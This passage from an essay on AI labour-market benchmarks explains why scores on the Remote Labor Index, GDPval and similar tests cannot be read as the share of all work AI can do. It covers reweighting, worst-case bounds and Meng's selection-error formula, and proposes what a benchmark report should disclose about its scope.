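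This supports using freelance work to see a change sooner, but not to measure how large the change will be for employees. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of nearly 50,000 Upwork freelancers that suggests AI is making highly skilled and less experienced workers more interchangeable. The Review adds that the implications "would seem to extend" to employees, and mentions AI-driven staffing changes at Amazon, Salesforce and JPMorgan Chase. Those changes may show that large employers are reorganising, but they don't show that skill and experience now matter less among their staff.

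### Matching projects to occupations

Turning a success rate on projects into a rate for an occupation requires assigning each project to an occupation. Mazeika and colleagues got little help from O*NET, partly because even its most detailed list of work activities is too general. For example, "Retrieve information from electronic sources" could be part of almost any computer project. A project can also fit several occupations. The apartment project in the index could belong to an architect, an interior designer or a drafter.

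Studies of how people use chatbots have run into the same difficulty, but researchers have been able to check those results against a national survey. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. They listed the ten most important O*NET activities for each worker's occupation and asked which the worker regularly did and which they had used AI for. They then compared the answers with published data from chats with Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot.

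The four sources disagree about which tasks people use AI for, with a correlation below 0.4 between any two of them. The ten most common tasks account for 46% to 61% of AI use in the chat data but 22% in the survey. More than 15% of OpenAI's chats fall under "Edit written materials or documents", but O*NET lists that task for occupations that employ only 2.4% of workers.

Bick and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to how the chats were sorted. If a lawyer asks a chatbot to tidy up a contract, the classification software labels the chat as editing, but under O*NET the work would fall under drafting legal documents. The software usually has no information showing that the user is a lawyer. The survey also has weaknesses, since it relies on workers' memories. It counts people rather than messages, so a few heavy users can strongly affect the chat data but not the survey.

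The survey uses the same detailed O*NET activities that Mazeika and colleagues had rejected. Bick and colleagues could use them because they knew each respondent's occupation, but freelance projects aren't labeled by occupation. Suppose an AI completes 60% of the editing jobs on a marketplace. The marketplace data can't show whether that result applies to professional editors, a small occupation, or to the editing that nearly every office worker does.

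Tasks also move between occupations. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), a report for OpenAI, found that 43.5% of occupation-specific ChatGPT messages concern tasks historically associated with a different occupation from the user's. These messages make up 16.8% of all work-related messages. If office managers start making their own brochures with AI, graphic designers could lose work before AI can do a designer's job. A benchmark score for design projects would not capture this, because the managers may accept work that a professional's client would reject.

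### What a perfect score would leave to people

Brand and Burnham argue that even very high scores on the index, GDPval and APEX-Agents would not mean AI had automated whole professions. The tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so an AI that passed them all would have shown that it can carry out instructions. People would still have to decide what needs doing, write the instructions and check the results. They expect people to move from doing the work by hand to delegating it, as programmers have done with coding agents.

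A simple calculation shows how much work could remain. Let $s$ be the share of working time that people spend on tasks of the kind in a benchmark, and let $v$ be the time needed to delegate and check the AI's work, as a fraction of the time the tasks used to take. If AI does all these tasks, the remaining share of working time is

$$(1-s) + s\,v$$

The bankers, consultants and lawyers surveyed for APEX-Agents spent 47% of their time on the core activities of their jobs. If AI could do all of those activities, and delegating and checking the work took a fifth as long as doing it, 62% of the working hours would remain. The one-fifth figure is hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that AI doesn't help with the other 53% of the job, such as meetings and messages.

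OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) points out that employment can grow even when each job takes fewer hours, if lower costs increase demand enough. If each job takes 62% of the hours it used to, demand has to rise by about 60% to keep everyone employed. The report adds that people might stay in a role that AI could largely perform, for example because customers want human contact or an institution needs someone to be accountable.

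The survey by Bick and colleagues offers some evidence that AI use doesn't simply follow AI ability. Several "exposure scores", which predict how much AI will affect each occupation, explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in actual use across occupations. Clerical and administrative workers tended to use AI less than predicted, possibly because of privacy and compliance rules. Use also varies among people in the same occupation. According to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column on the survey, at least 20% of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, but only 40% of occupations have at least half of their workers using it.

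Mazeika and colleagues give a reason to draw broader conclusions from high scores. They compare AI with the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did calculations by hand but couldn't do the new jobs those people moved into. An AI that could do all current remote work, and had not merely learned the test, would probably have general skills that let it do new kinds of work too. The argument is reasonable for an AI that can do all remote work, but a perfect score on the index would not establish that an AI can, because it would not show how well the AI copes with vague requests, uncooperative colleagues or projects that change halfway through.

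### Reweighting to a target population

Reweighting, which survey statisticians call post-stratification, replaces each type's share of the pool, $w_k$, with its share of the target population, $W_k$:

$$\hat R_{\text{target}} = \sum_k W_k\,\hat p_k$$

where $\hat p_k$ is the measured success rate on that type.

Suppose a pool of 240 projects contains 24 software projects and 216 others. An agent completes 12 of the software projects (50%) and 26 of the others (12%), for a total of 38, or 15.8%. The total and score are those of the best agent on the Remote Labor Index, but the split between software and other work is invented. If half the jobs in the target population are software, the reweighted rate is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 12%, or 31%.

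The correction makes the result less precise because half of the new estimate depends on only 24 software projects, which raises the standard error from 2.4 to 5.2 percentage points. Dividing the pool more finely makes this worse. With 23 categories, the index averages about ten projects per category, and one success out of ten has a Wilson interval from 2% to 40%.

Good weights can also be hard to find. The company Vollna counted more than 2.2 million projects posted on Upwork in 2025, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article on freelance platforms. A full set of such counts by category could supply weights for Upwork. For work in general, OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) presents data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. But these data show what people use ChatGPT for, so using them as weights would introduce the bias towards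 general activities that Bick and colleagues found in chat data.

Even perfect weights can't correct for differences within a type, for example if the software projects in the pool all have complete briefs and the ones in the target population don't.

Reweighting can't account for work that isn't in the pool. To represent type $k$, each task of that type needs a weight of $W_k/w_k$. For customer service, which the Remote Labor Index excludes, $w_k$ is zero, so the weight is undefined. Analysts can drop the missing types and scale up the other weights until they add up to 1, but this assumes that AI does equally well on the missing work and the rest.

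### Bounds when some work is missing

A safer approach is to calculate the lowest and highest values that the overall rate could have. Let $c$ be the coverage, $r$ the success rate on the covered work and $u$ the unknown rate on everything else. The overall rate is

$$T = c\,r + (1-c)\,u$$

The unknown rate must lie between 0 and 1, so

$$c\,r \;\le\; T \;\le\; c\,r + (1-c)$$

Economists call these worst-case bounds and associate them with Charles Manski, who developed the approach from the late 1980s.

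If all of Upwork's categories count equally, the Remote Labor Index's best published score of 15.8% could mean that AI can do as little as 6% of the work on Upwork (0.36 × 15.8%) or as much as 70% (64 points more). The 2025 score of 2.5% gave bounds of 1% and 65%, so the "97% failure" that UNU reported for remote work could have been as low as 35% on Upwork alone.

The distance between the bounds is always $1-c$, so testing more projects from the same 23 categories would not narrow it. The bounds leave out sampling error and hold only if the 15.8% is accurate for all the work in the covered categories. Many jobs in those categories could not have entered the index, for example because they require conversations with the client. If half the jobs in those categories were ineligible, coverage would fall to 18% and the bounds would widen to 3% and 85%. At the invented coverage of 3.6% for all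 remote work, the bounds would be 0.6% and 97%.

Narrower bounds require assumptions about the missing work. If experts agreed that AI could complete between 5% and 40% of it, the bounds for Upwork's categories would become 9% and 31%. Critics could then dispute those assumptions, perhaps by testing an agent on a small sample of customer service or writing jobs. Even 20 such jobs would be more informative about the missing work than another 200 video projects.

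### Meng's formula for selection error

The bounds allow for anything that could be true of the missing work. Another approach is to assume an error of a given size and calculate how strongly the selection of tasks would have to depend on AI's ability to do them. In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an exact formula relating the error to this dependence.

Imagine a list of all $N$ jobs in the target population, of which $n$ end up in the pool. For each job, let $Y$ be 1 if the AI can do it and 0 if not, and let $I$ be 1 if the job is in the pool and 0 if not. Let $f = n/N$ be the fraction of jobs in the pool. The average of $I \times Y$ over the whole list is $f$ times the success rate in the pool, so the covariance of $I$ and $Y$ is

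$$\operatorname{cov}(I,Y) = f\,(\text{pool rate} - \text{true rate})$$

A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of $I$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$ and that of $Y$ is $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, where $P$ is the true rate. Rearranging gives Meng's formula:

$$\text{pool rate} - \text{true rate} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sqrt{P(1-P)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between being in the pool and being doable by AI.

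Suppose a benchmark has 240 tasks from a population of 3 million jobs, and AI can do 40% of those jobs. The middle term is about 112 and the last is 0.49. A correlation of −0.005 then produces an error of −0.005 × 112 × 0.49, or about −27 percentage points. The published score is therefore about 13%.

Correlations with $I$ are bound to be small when nearly every job is outside the pool, so even a correlation of −0.005 can reflect a strong preference for jobs that AI can't do. In this example, the pool's 240 tasks include about 30 of the 1.2 million jobs that AI can do and 210 of the 1.8 million that it can't, so a job that AI can't do was between four and five times as likely to enter the pool. A builder could easily produce a preference this strong by leaving out easy categories or rewriting tasks until models fail.

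Random sampling also produces small correlations by chance, typically of about $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.0006 for 3 million jobs. The −0.005 in the example is almost nine times as large. Meng's formula also gives the size of a random sample that would typically be as far from the true rate:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

For estimating what share of the 3 million jobs AI can do, the 240 selected tasks are no better than about three jobs drawn at random. If the builder selected 2,400 tasks with the same preference, the correlation would strengthen to −0.016 and the error would remain 27 points.

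Nobody can calculate $\rho$ from the benchmark alone, because that would require knowing which jobs outside the pool AI can do. But the formula can still show how sensitive a score is to $\rho$. Suppose $\rho$ for a pool of 240 tasks from 3 million jobs could be anywhere between −0.005 and 0.005. A published rate of 15.8% is then compatible with any true rate from about 4% to 44%.

### Errors in both directions

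If the correlation in the first example were +0.005, the published score would be 67% instead of 13%. Filters of both kinds are common. The Remote Labor Index left out both client-facing work and writing.

UNU's article mentions only the filters that favoured the AI, and not that Mazeika and colleagues also left out writing because it was too easy. It says they excluded customer service, project management and other interactive work "because they're even harder to automate", and concludes that the 2.5% "is for the easy stuff". The reason the researchers gave was that such work was unsuitable for a standardised test.

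The overall direction depends on how much work each filter removes. Suppose AI can do 16% of the work in a pool that covers half of the target population. The other half is writing, where AI can do 60%, and client-facing work, where it can do none.

| Missing work | True rate | Score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% writing, 30% client-facing | 20% | 16% | 4 points too low |
| 10% writing, 40% client-facing | 14% | 16% | 2 points too high |

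A score from the same pool of tasks and the same AI can therefore be too high or too low, depending on the population a reader applies it to. UpBench deliberately uses simple jobs, so its score probably overstates how much of Upwork's work the tested agents could do. But it may understate what the same models could do with web access and better tools.

GDPval could mislead readers in the opposite direction from the early Remote Labor Index. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 matched or beat experts in 84.9% of comparisons. Someone who took this for the share of office work that AI can do would conclude that automation was nearly complete. They would be making the same mistake as UNU, which was to ignore the work that was never in the pool of tasks.

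### Tracking change with a fixed pool

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that a pool of tasks doesn't need to represent all work to show whether AI is improving. Statisticians track inflation with a fixed basket of goods, even though no household buys exactly that basket. Mazeika and colleagues make this comparison for autoflation, their measure of how much AI lowers the cost of completing the 240 projects. This is a good argument if the tasks and test conditions stay the same and the purpose is to track progress on that kind of work.

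The bounds show what a fixed pool can reveal about the wider population. If the score on the covered work changes by $\Delta r$ and the unknown rate on the missing work changes by $\Delta u$, the overall rate changes by

$$\Delta T = c\,\Delta r + (1-c)\,\Delta u$$

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose by 13.3 points between October 2025 and July 2026. If AI didn't get worse at the work missing from the index, the rate across all of Upwork's categories, counted equally, must have risen by at least 0.36 × 13.3, or 4.8 points. That assumption is much weaker than the ones needed to estimate the level, so the tracking argument has some force. But the formula gives no useful upper limit, because AI might have improved a lot at the missing work.

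The size of the change also depends on the pool of tasks. The best published GDPval score rose by 37 points in seven months, from 47.6% to 84.9%. The two tests look more alike when compared by odds, the number of successes per failure, which grew by a factor of 7.3 on the Remote Labor Index and 6.2 on GDPval. Two tests are too few to establish a pattern, but AI improved a lot on both, even though the percentages make progress look much faster on GDPval.

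The rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index is also harder to interpret because tools and time limits changed between rounds. Some of the rise may come from those changes rather than from more capable AI systems.

The marketplace has also been changing. Huxiu reports that the number of entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the market as a whole. In Vollna's figures for 2025, writing projects fell by 32% and translation projects by 20%. This pattern began soon after ChatGPT appeared. CSH's *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?* describes a study of over 3 million job postings that found jobs for writing "About Us" pages fell by half. These declines are consistent with clients using AI for simple work instead of hiring someone, though AI may not have caused all of them.

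If clients stop posting jobs that AI can do, a fixed pool of jobs and the current marketplace will give different success rates. Suppose clients post 100 jobs a week and AI can do 40 of them. Clients then start using AI to do half of those 40 themselves, so they post only 80 jobs, of which AI can do 20. The success rate on posted jobs falls from 40% to 25%, although the AI is no worse. A fixed pool would still show 40%, which makes it better for tracking AI's ability but worse for describing the jobs that freelancers can now apply for.

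OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork that shares its main title with Chin and Richmond's report, found that clients were also combining tasks in new ways and asking for AI in more kinds of work. According to figures from the study reported in Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), fixed-price postings related to AI had budgets about 52% higher than other postings in the same subcategory and month, and AI-related hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours in their first 90 days. Posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, which suggests that the projects are larger rather than better paid per hour. However, the three figures come from different sets of contracts and don't show that AI caused the differences.

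The Remote Labor Index doesn't reflect these changes because its 240 projects are fixed. Mazeika and colleagues note that most of the projects with known dates were finished within the previous five years, so the index's picture of the marketplace was already partly out of date when they published it.

Price statisticians deal with this by periodically replacing the basket and pricing the old and new baskets together during an overlap to join the two series. Benchmark builders can similarly test the same models on both versions of a benchmark, but Cognition's results for FrontierCode show why joining the scores may be harder. Claude Opus 5.5's score on version 2.0 was 83% of its score on version 1.1, while the figure for Cognition's own SWE-2 was only 48%. No single conversion factor fits both models, so an estimate of progress across the two versions would depend on which model Cognition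 used to connect them.

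## How an evaluation report should state its scope

Reweighting a score or putting bounds on it requires information that only the benchmark's builders have, such as where they looked for tasks and which ones they rejected. Since 2025, researchers and government agencies have published a good deal of guidance on reporting AI evaluations, nearly all of it voluntary. Most of this guidance is about explaining what a test measures, and less of it concerns the choice of tasks.

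### The existing guidance

In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes it as voluntary guidance, mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI systems. The draft advises evaluators to define what they want to find out, then select benchmarks that suit that purpose. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from researchers at Princeton University, quotes the draft's advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". With a result for every task, readers could group the tasks by type and calculate their own rates.

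NIST's AI 800-3, a report on statistical models, followed in February and isn't binding either. In it, NIST encourages evaluators to state whether they are estimating benchmark accuracy, on a test's fixed tasks, or generalized accuracy, across similar tasks. How far the two margins of error differ depends on how often the evaluators repeat the test. Suppose a model attempts each of $n$ tasks $m$ times. Let $p_i$ be its chance of passing task $i$, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of $p_i$ across the tasks. The squared standard errors are approximately

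$$\mathrm{SE}^2_{\text{benchmark}} = \frac{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}{nm} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{SE}^2_{\text{generalized}} = \mathrm{SE}^2_{\text{benchmark}} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Suppose a model always passes 24 of a test's 240 tasks, passes each of another 28 half the time, and never passes the rest. Its expected score is 15.8%. After one run, the standard error is 1.1 points for benchmark accuracy (on these 240 tasks) and 2.4 points for generalized accuracy (on the wider population of tasks). After ten runs, the first falls to 0.35 points but the second only to 2.1. Repeating the test makes the estimate of benchmark accuracy very precise, but a much better estimate of generalized accuracy requires more tasks.

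*Best Practice* (2026), a voluntary guide for third-party evaluators, says they should specify what a test covers, acknowledge what it excludes and consider how well it covers the relevant tasks. Nine countries and the European Union produced the guide in July 2026 through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, building on AI 800-2. The guide also warns that automatic marking can push evaluators towards testing abilities that a machine can easily score. The Remote Labor Index used human graders, but it narrowed its pool of tasks in a similar way by requiring work that graders could view on a web platform. The guide doesn't cover building new tests or interpreting results, and it leaves many questions about testing agents to other documents.

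Some of the network's wording closely matches an academic checklist from the year before, in *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). For that paper, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences for construct validity, or whether a test measures what its builders want it to measure. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling, where builders define a range of possible tasks and draw from it by chance. More than half used targeted sampling at least in part, choosing tasks deliberately to cover the range. Convenience sampling, or using whatever data was easy to get, was also common, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for it. In one passage, 12.3% of benchmarks relied on it entirely and "another 27.0%" partly, while in a later one the total is 27.0%.

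Bean and colleagues recommend choosing tasks by random sampling, or by stratified sampling, which draws separately from each type of task. They also recommend that builders publish the completed checklist as an appendix and explain any items they skipped. Their percentages are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who assessed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately. The review also stops in 2024 and leaves out tests that companies release without peer review, so it doesn't cover the recent tests of paid work.

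*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) offers another voluntary checklist, this one for tests of agents. It mainly covers whether agents can pass each task only if they have the relevant ability, and whether successful attempts are marked as successes. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular tests and found gaps in the reporting of all ten.

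One of these was τ-bench, a test of customer service. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent passes these by leaving the records unchanged. An agent that did nothing scored 38%, higher than an agent built on GPT-4o. In the retail section, where 6% of the tasks are impossible, doing nothing would score about 6%. Readers need to know the share of impossible tasks to see that an agent with no ability can score 38% in the airline section.

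The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) is the closest thing to a binding rule on stating scope. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies to signatories whose models pose "systemic risk". Their evaluations must have external validity, meaning that the results indicate how the model behaves outside the test. One way to demonstrate this is to document how the test differs from the real world, which is close to a scope statement. But the chapter concerns dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons, so a signatory could still publish a percentage for office work without explaining what it covers.

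NIST is still adding to its guidance. Its August 2026 draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, sets out a four-stage method that organisations can use to design assessments around their own goals. A company that tests AI on its own work has less need to generalise from tasks that someone else chose.

Current reporting falls well short of the guidance. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results from 635 benchmarks and checked how much of the recommended documentation their system contained for each benchmark. The median was 10.7%, though some of the missing information may exist in places their software didn't capture. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so readers usually can't compare one account of a test with another.

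### A flow diagram for tasks

Leaving frail patients out of a drug trial can similarly make the drug look safer, and the final number of participants doesn't reveal the omission. CONSORT, a widely used reporting standard for randomised trials, therefore includes a flow diagram. It shows how many people the researchers considered, how many they excluded and why, how many they assigned to each treatment, how many dropped out and how many they counted in the results.

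Bean and colleagues published similar counts for their review of benchmarks.

| Step | Articles removed | Articles left |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting papers from six conferences | | 46,114 |
| Searching titles and abstracts for keywords | 43,925 | 2,189 |
| Screening by GPT-4o mini | 1,667 | 522 |
| Reading by experts | 77 | 445 |

Software made nearly all the exclusions. If GPT-4o mini had wrongly rejected 5% of the 1,667 articles, the review would have lost 83 benchmarks, more than the experts removed. Bean and colleagues compared the model's decisions with human decisions on 50 articles and found good but imperfect agreement.

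A benchmark's diagram would count tasks in the same way, with a separate line for those that builders removed because models passed them. For Humanity's Last Exam, that line would include more than 80% of contributors' attempts to write a question. A reader who saw that figure beside the exam's low early scores would understand that the exam consists of the questions left after models had answered most of the submissions.

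A task can have several faults, so it could be counted more than once. In OpenAI's screening of SWE-bench, at least 31% of the tasks must have had both an unclear description and unfair tests. Builders can avoid double counting by listing the faults in order and counting each task under the first one that applies.

The numbers in a flow diagram have to add up, which also helps researchers catch mistakes. A diagram for the Remote Labor Index would have exposed the paper's inconsistent counts of categories and projects.

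### What pollsters disclose

A benchmark builder also has to explain where the tasks came from, and opinion polling has established rules for this kind of disclosure. The American Association for Public Opinion Research expects pollsters to disclose who paid for a poll, the population it is meant to represent, and the list or panel used to find respondents. They should also give the dates, the number of respondents, the wording of the questions, and how the results were weighted. If a pollster discloses that it used only landline numbers, readers can see that the poll could not reach people without a landline.

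For a random sample, the association accepts the usual formula for the margin of error. Pollsters who publish a margin of error for a volunteer online panel must also explain the assumptions behind it. Most benchmarks are more like the volunteer panel, because few use random sampling. A report that gives an interval around a benchmark score should therefore state its assumptions too, such as that the tasks are a random draw from a larger set of similar tasks.

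Pollsters can compare their respondents with a census and adjust the weights, but benchmark builders have no census of remote work tasks. Builders will often have to report that they don't know what share of the target population their sampling frame covers. Saying so is still useful, because readers might otherwise assume that the frame covers everything.

### What to report

A report on a benchmark score should state:

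1. The target population.
2. The sampling frame, and how much of the target population it covers, if anyone knows.
3. The exclusions, with a count and a reason for each.
4. Whether any model's performance influenced the selection, which models the builders used, and how many tasks they dropped or rewrote as a result.
5. The weights, such as whether tasks count equally or by price.
6. The results for each type of task, with the number of tasks.
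7. A confidence interval and the assumption behind it.
8. The date, the version of the test, and the tools and limits the model had.
9. The claims that the figure does not support.

The date of an evaluation matters even when the benchmark's tasks stay the same. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section of OSWorld, a test of computer use, no longer worked because the websites had changed. This lowered one leading agent's score on the section by 28 points, so scores from before and after the changes would not be comparable.

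The last item should cover the false conclusions that people are most likely to draw from a score, since nobody can list them all. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what someone is claiming about an AI system, what they tested and what evidence connects the two. Benchmark builders can ask these questions about the headlines they expect. For a test of paid work, those headlines would likely be about the share of all jobs that AI can do or the number of workers it will replace.

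Readers are also likely to confuse an agent's success rate with its reliability. The Princeton researchers point out that an agent with a 70% success rate might fail the same tasks every time or different tasks on each run. A company can avoid giving the agent tasks it always fails, but can't plan around unpredictable failures. They add that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. If the evaluators ran each task only once, their report should say that the score does not show how consistently the agent would succeed.

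### Rewriting "AI fails 97.5% of remote work"

This headline circulated in various forms after the first results from the Remote Labor Index. A version with its scope could read:

> In October 2025, the best AI agent tested matched or beat a professional's work on 6 of 240 self-contained freelance projects (2.5%). The projects covered 23 of Upwork's 64 job categories, included little writing, and did not require talking to a client.

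The other details fit in a table.

| Item | Remote Labor Index, first round |
|---|---|
| Target population | Self-contained freelance projects that one person can do remotely |
| Sampling frame | Upwork's job categories, plus some projects found online; share of all remote work unknown |
| Exclusions | 41 of 64 categories, some by rule and others because they ended up with no projects; over 60% of the 550 samples from freelancers |
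| Influence of model performance | Most writing categories dropped because AI could already do much of the work; no single projects dropped for this reason |
| Weights | Every project counts equally; weighted by price, the rate is 1.2% |
| Results by type | Successes mostly in audio and image work; too few for a reliable rate in each category |
| Interval | 1.2% to 5.3%, treating the projects as a random draw from similar ones |
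| Date and conditions | October 2025; the best agent, Manus, ran as a finished commercial product |
| Claims not supported | That AI fails 97.5% of all remote work or of all jobs on Upwork; that its drafts are useless; that later agents will do equally badly |

Besides changing the target population, the original headline referred to the best agent tested as "AI" and to work that was worse than a professional's as work that "fails".

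A newspaper wouldn't print the whole table or even the whole sentence, but it could use the headline "Best AI agent matched professionals on 6 of 240 freelance projects", which is only five words longer than the original and fixes most of what was wrong with it. The count also shows how few successes there were, which a percentage hides. The headline has no room to mention the missing writing jobs, so the article should mention them in its first paragraph.

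### Will journalists ignore it?

Many probably will, since the cautions in the Remote Labor Index paper and the report behind "95% of AI pilots fail" did little to stop misleading headlines.

In both cases, however, the researchers had put the cautions in one place and a much broader claim in another. Builders can avoid this by stating the scope in the same sentence as the number, and using that sentence in the abstract, the caption and the press release. A journalist could then leave out the scope only by deliberately cutting it. OpenAI did this for GDPval in its GPT-5.5 announcement, where it described the work as well specified.

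Scope statements also help people other than journalists. An employer deciding whether to buy an agent can compare the task mix with the company's own work, and an economist can reweight the results. Reuel and colleagues designed separate displays of the same records for researchers and policy readers, so neither group has to read through details that only the other needs.

### Private tests

Builders can keep their tasks secret and still publish most of a scope statement, because most of it consists of counts, rules and categories. The International Network recommends secrecy so that AI companies can't train models on the tasks, while Zhu and colleagues encourage builders to publish their data. Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private but publishes how many projects they come from. NIST publishes the results of its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which tests models on hidden data,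 and tells readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks.

Some details could reveal too much about the hidden tasks. If a category contains a single task, even a short description might help a company prepare for it. Builders can merge very small categories or release a few sample tasks, as the Remote Labor Index did with ten of its projects. When they report results on individual tasks, they can replace the descriptions with code numbers and broad types. Readers then have to trust that the builders sorted the hidden tasks correctly, so an outside auditor should check a random selection under a confidentiality agreement.

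### Small groups of tasks

Rates for small groups of tasks are noisy, and a table full of them can mislead readers. With ten tasks in a category and a true success rate of 16%, the standard error is almost 12 points. A reader who looks through 23 such categories will probably find a few that look surprisingly good or bad by chance.

Builders can reduce this risk by publishing counts as well as percentages, since "4 of 10" looks much less certain than "40%". They should also choose the categories before seeing the results, so that they can't pick a grouping that makes a model look better. Noisy rates are still useful when averaged. With equal weights for all 23 categories, the standard error falls from almost 12 points for a single category to 2.4 for the average, because the chance errors partly cancel out.

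Statisticians can also improve the estimate for a small group by using information from the others. NIST describes generalized linear mixed models as a promising approach, which can give more precise results in return for more assumptions. A simplified version of the idea is

$$\tilde p_k = \lambda_k\,\hat p_k + (1-\lambda_k)\,\bar p \qquad\qquad \lambda_k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \bar p(1-\bar p)/n_k}$$

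where $\hat p_k$ is the measured rate on type $k$, $n_k$ is the number of tasks of that type, $\bar p$ is the average rate across all types, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true rates between types. Suppose the average is 16% and $\tau$ is ten points. A model that passes four out of ten tasks of one type gets an estimate of 26% instead of 40%. If it passes 40 out of 100, the estimate is 37%, because the larger group needs less help from the others. The method can also pull a type that really is unusual too far towards the average, so builders should publish the original counts alongside the estimates.
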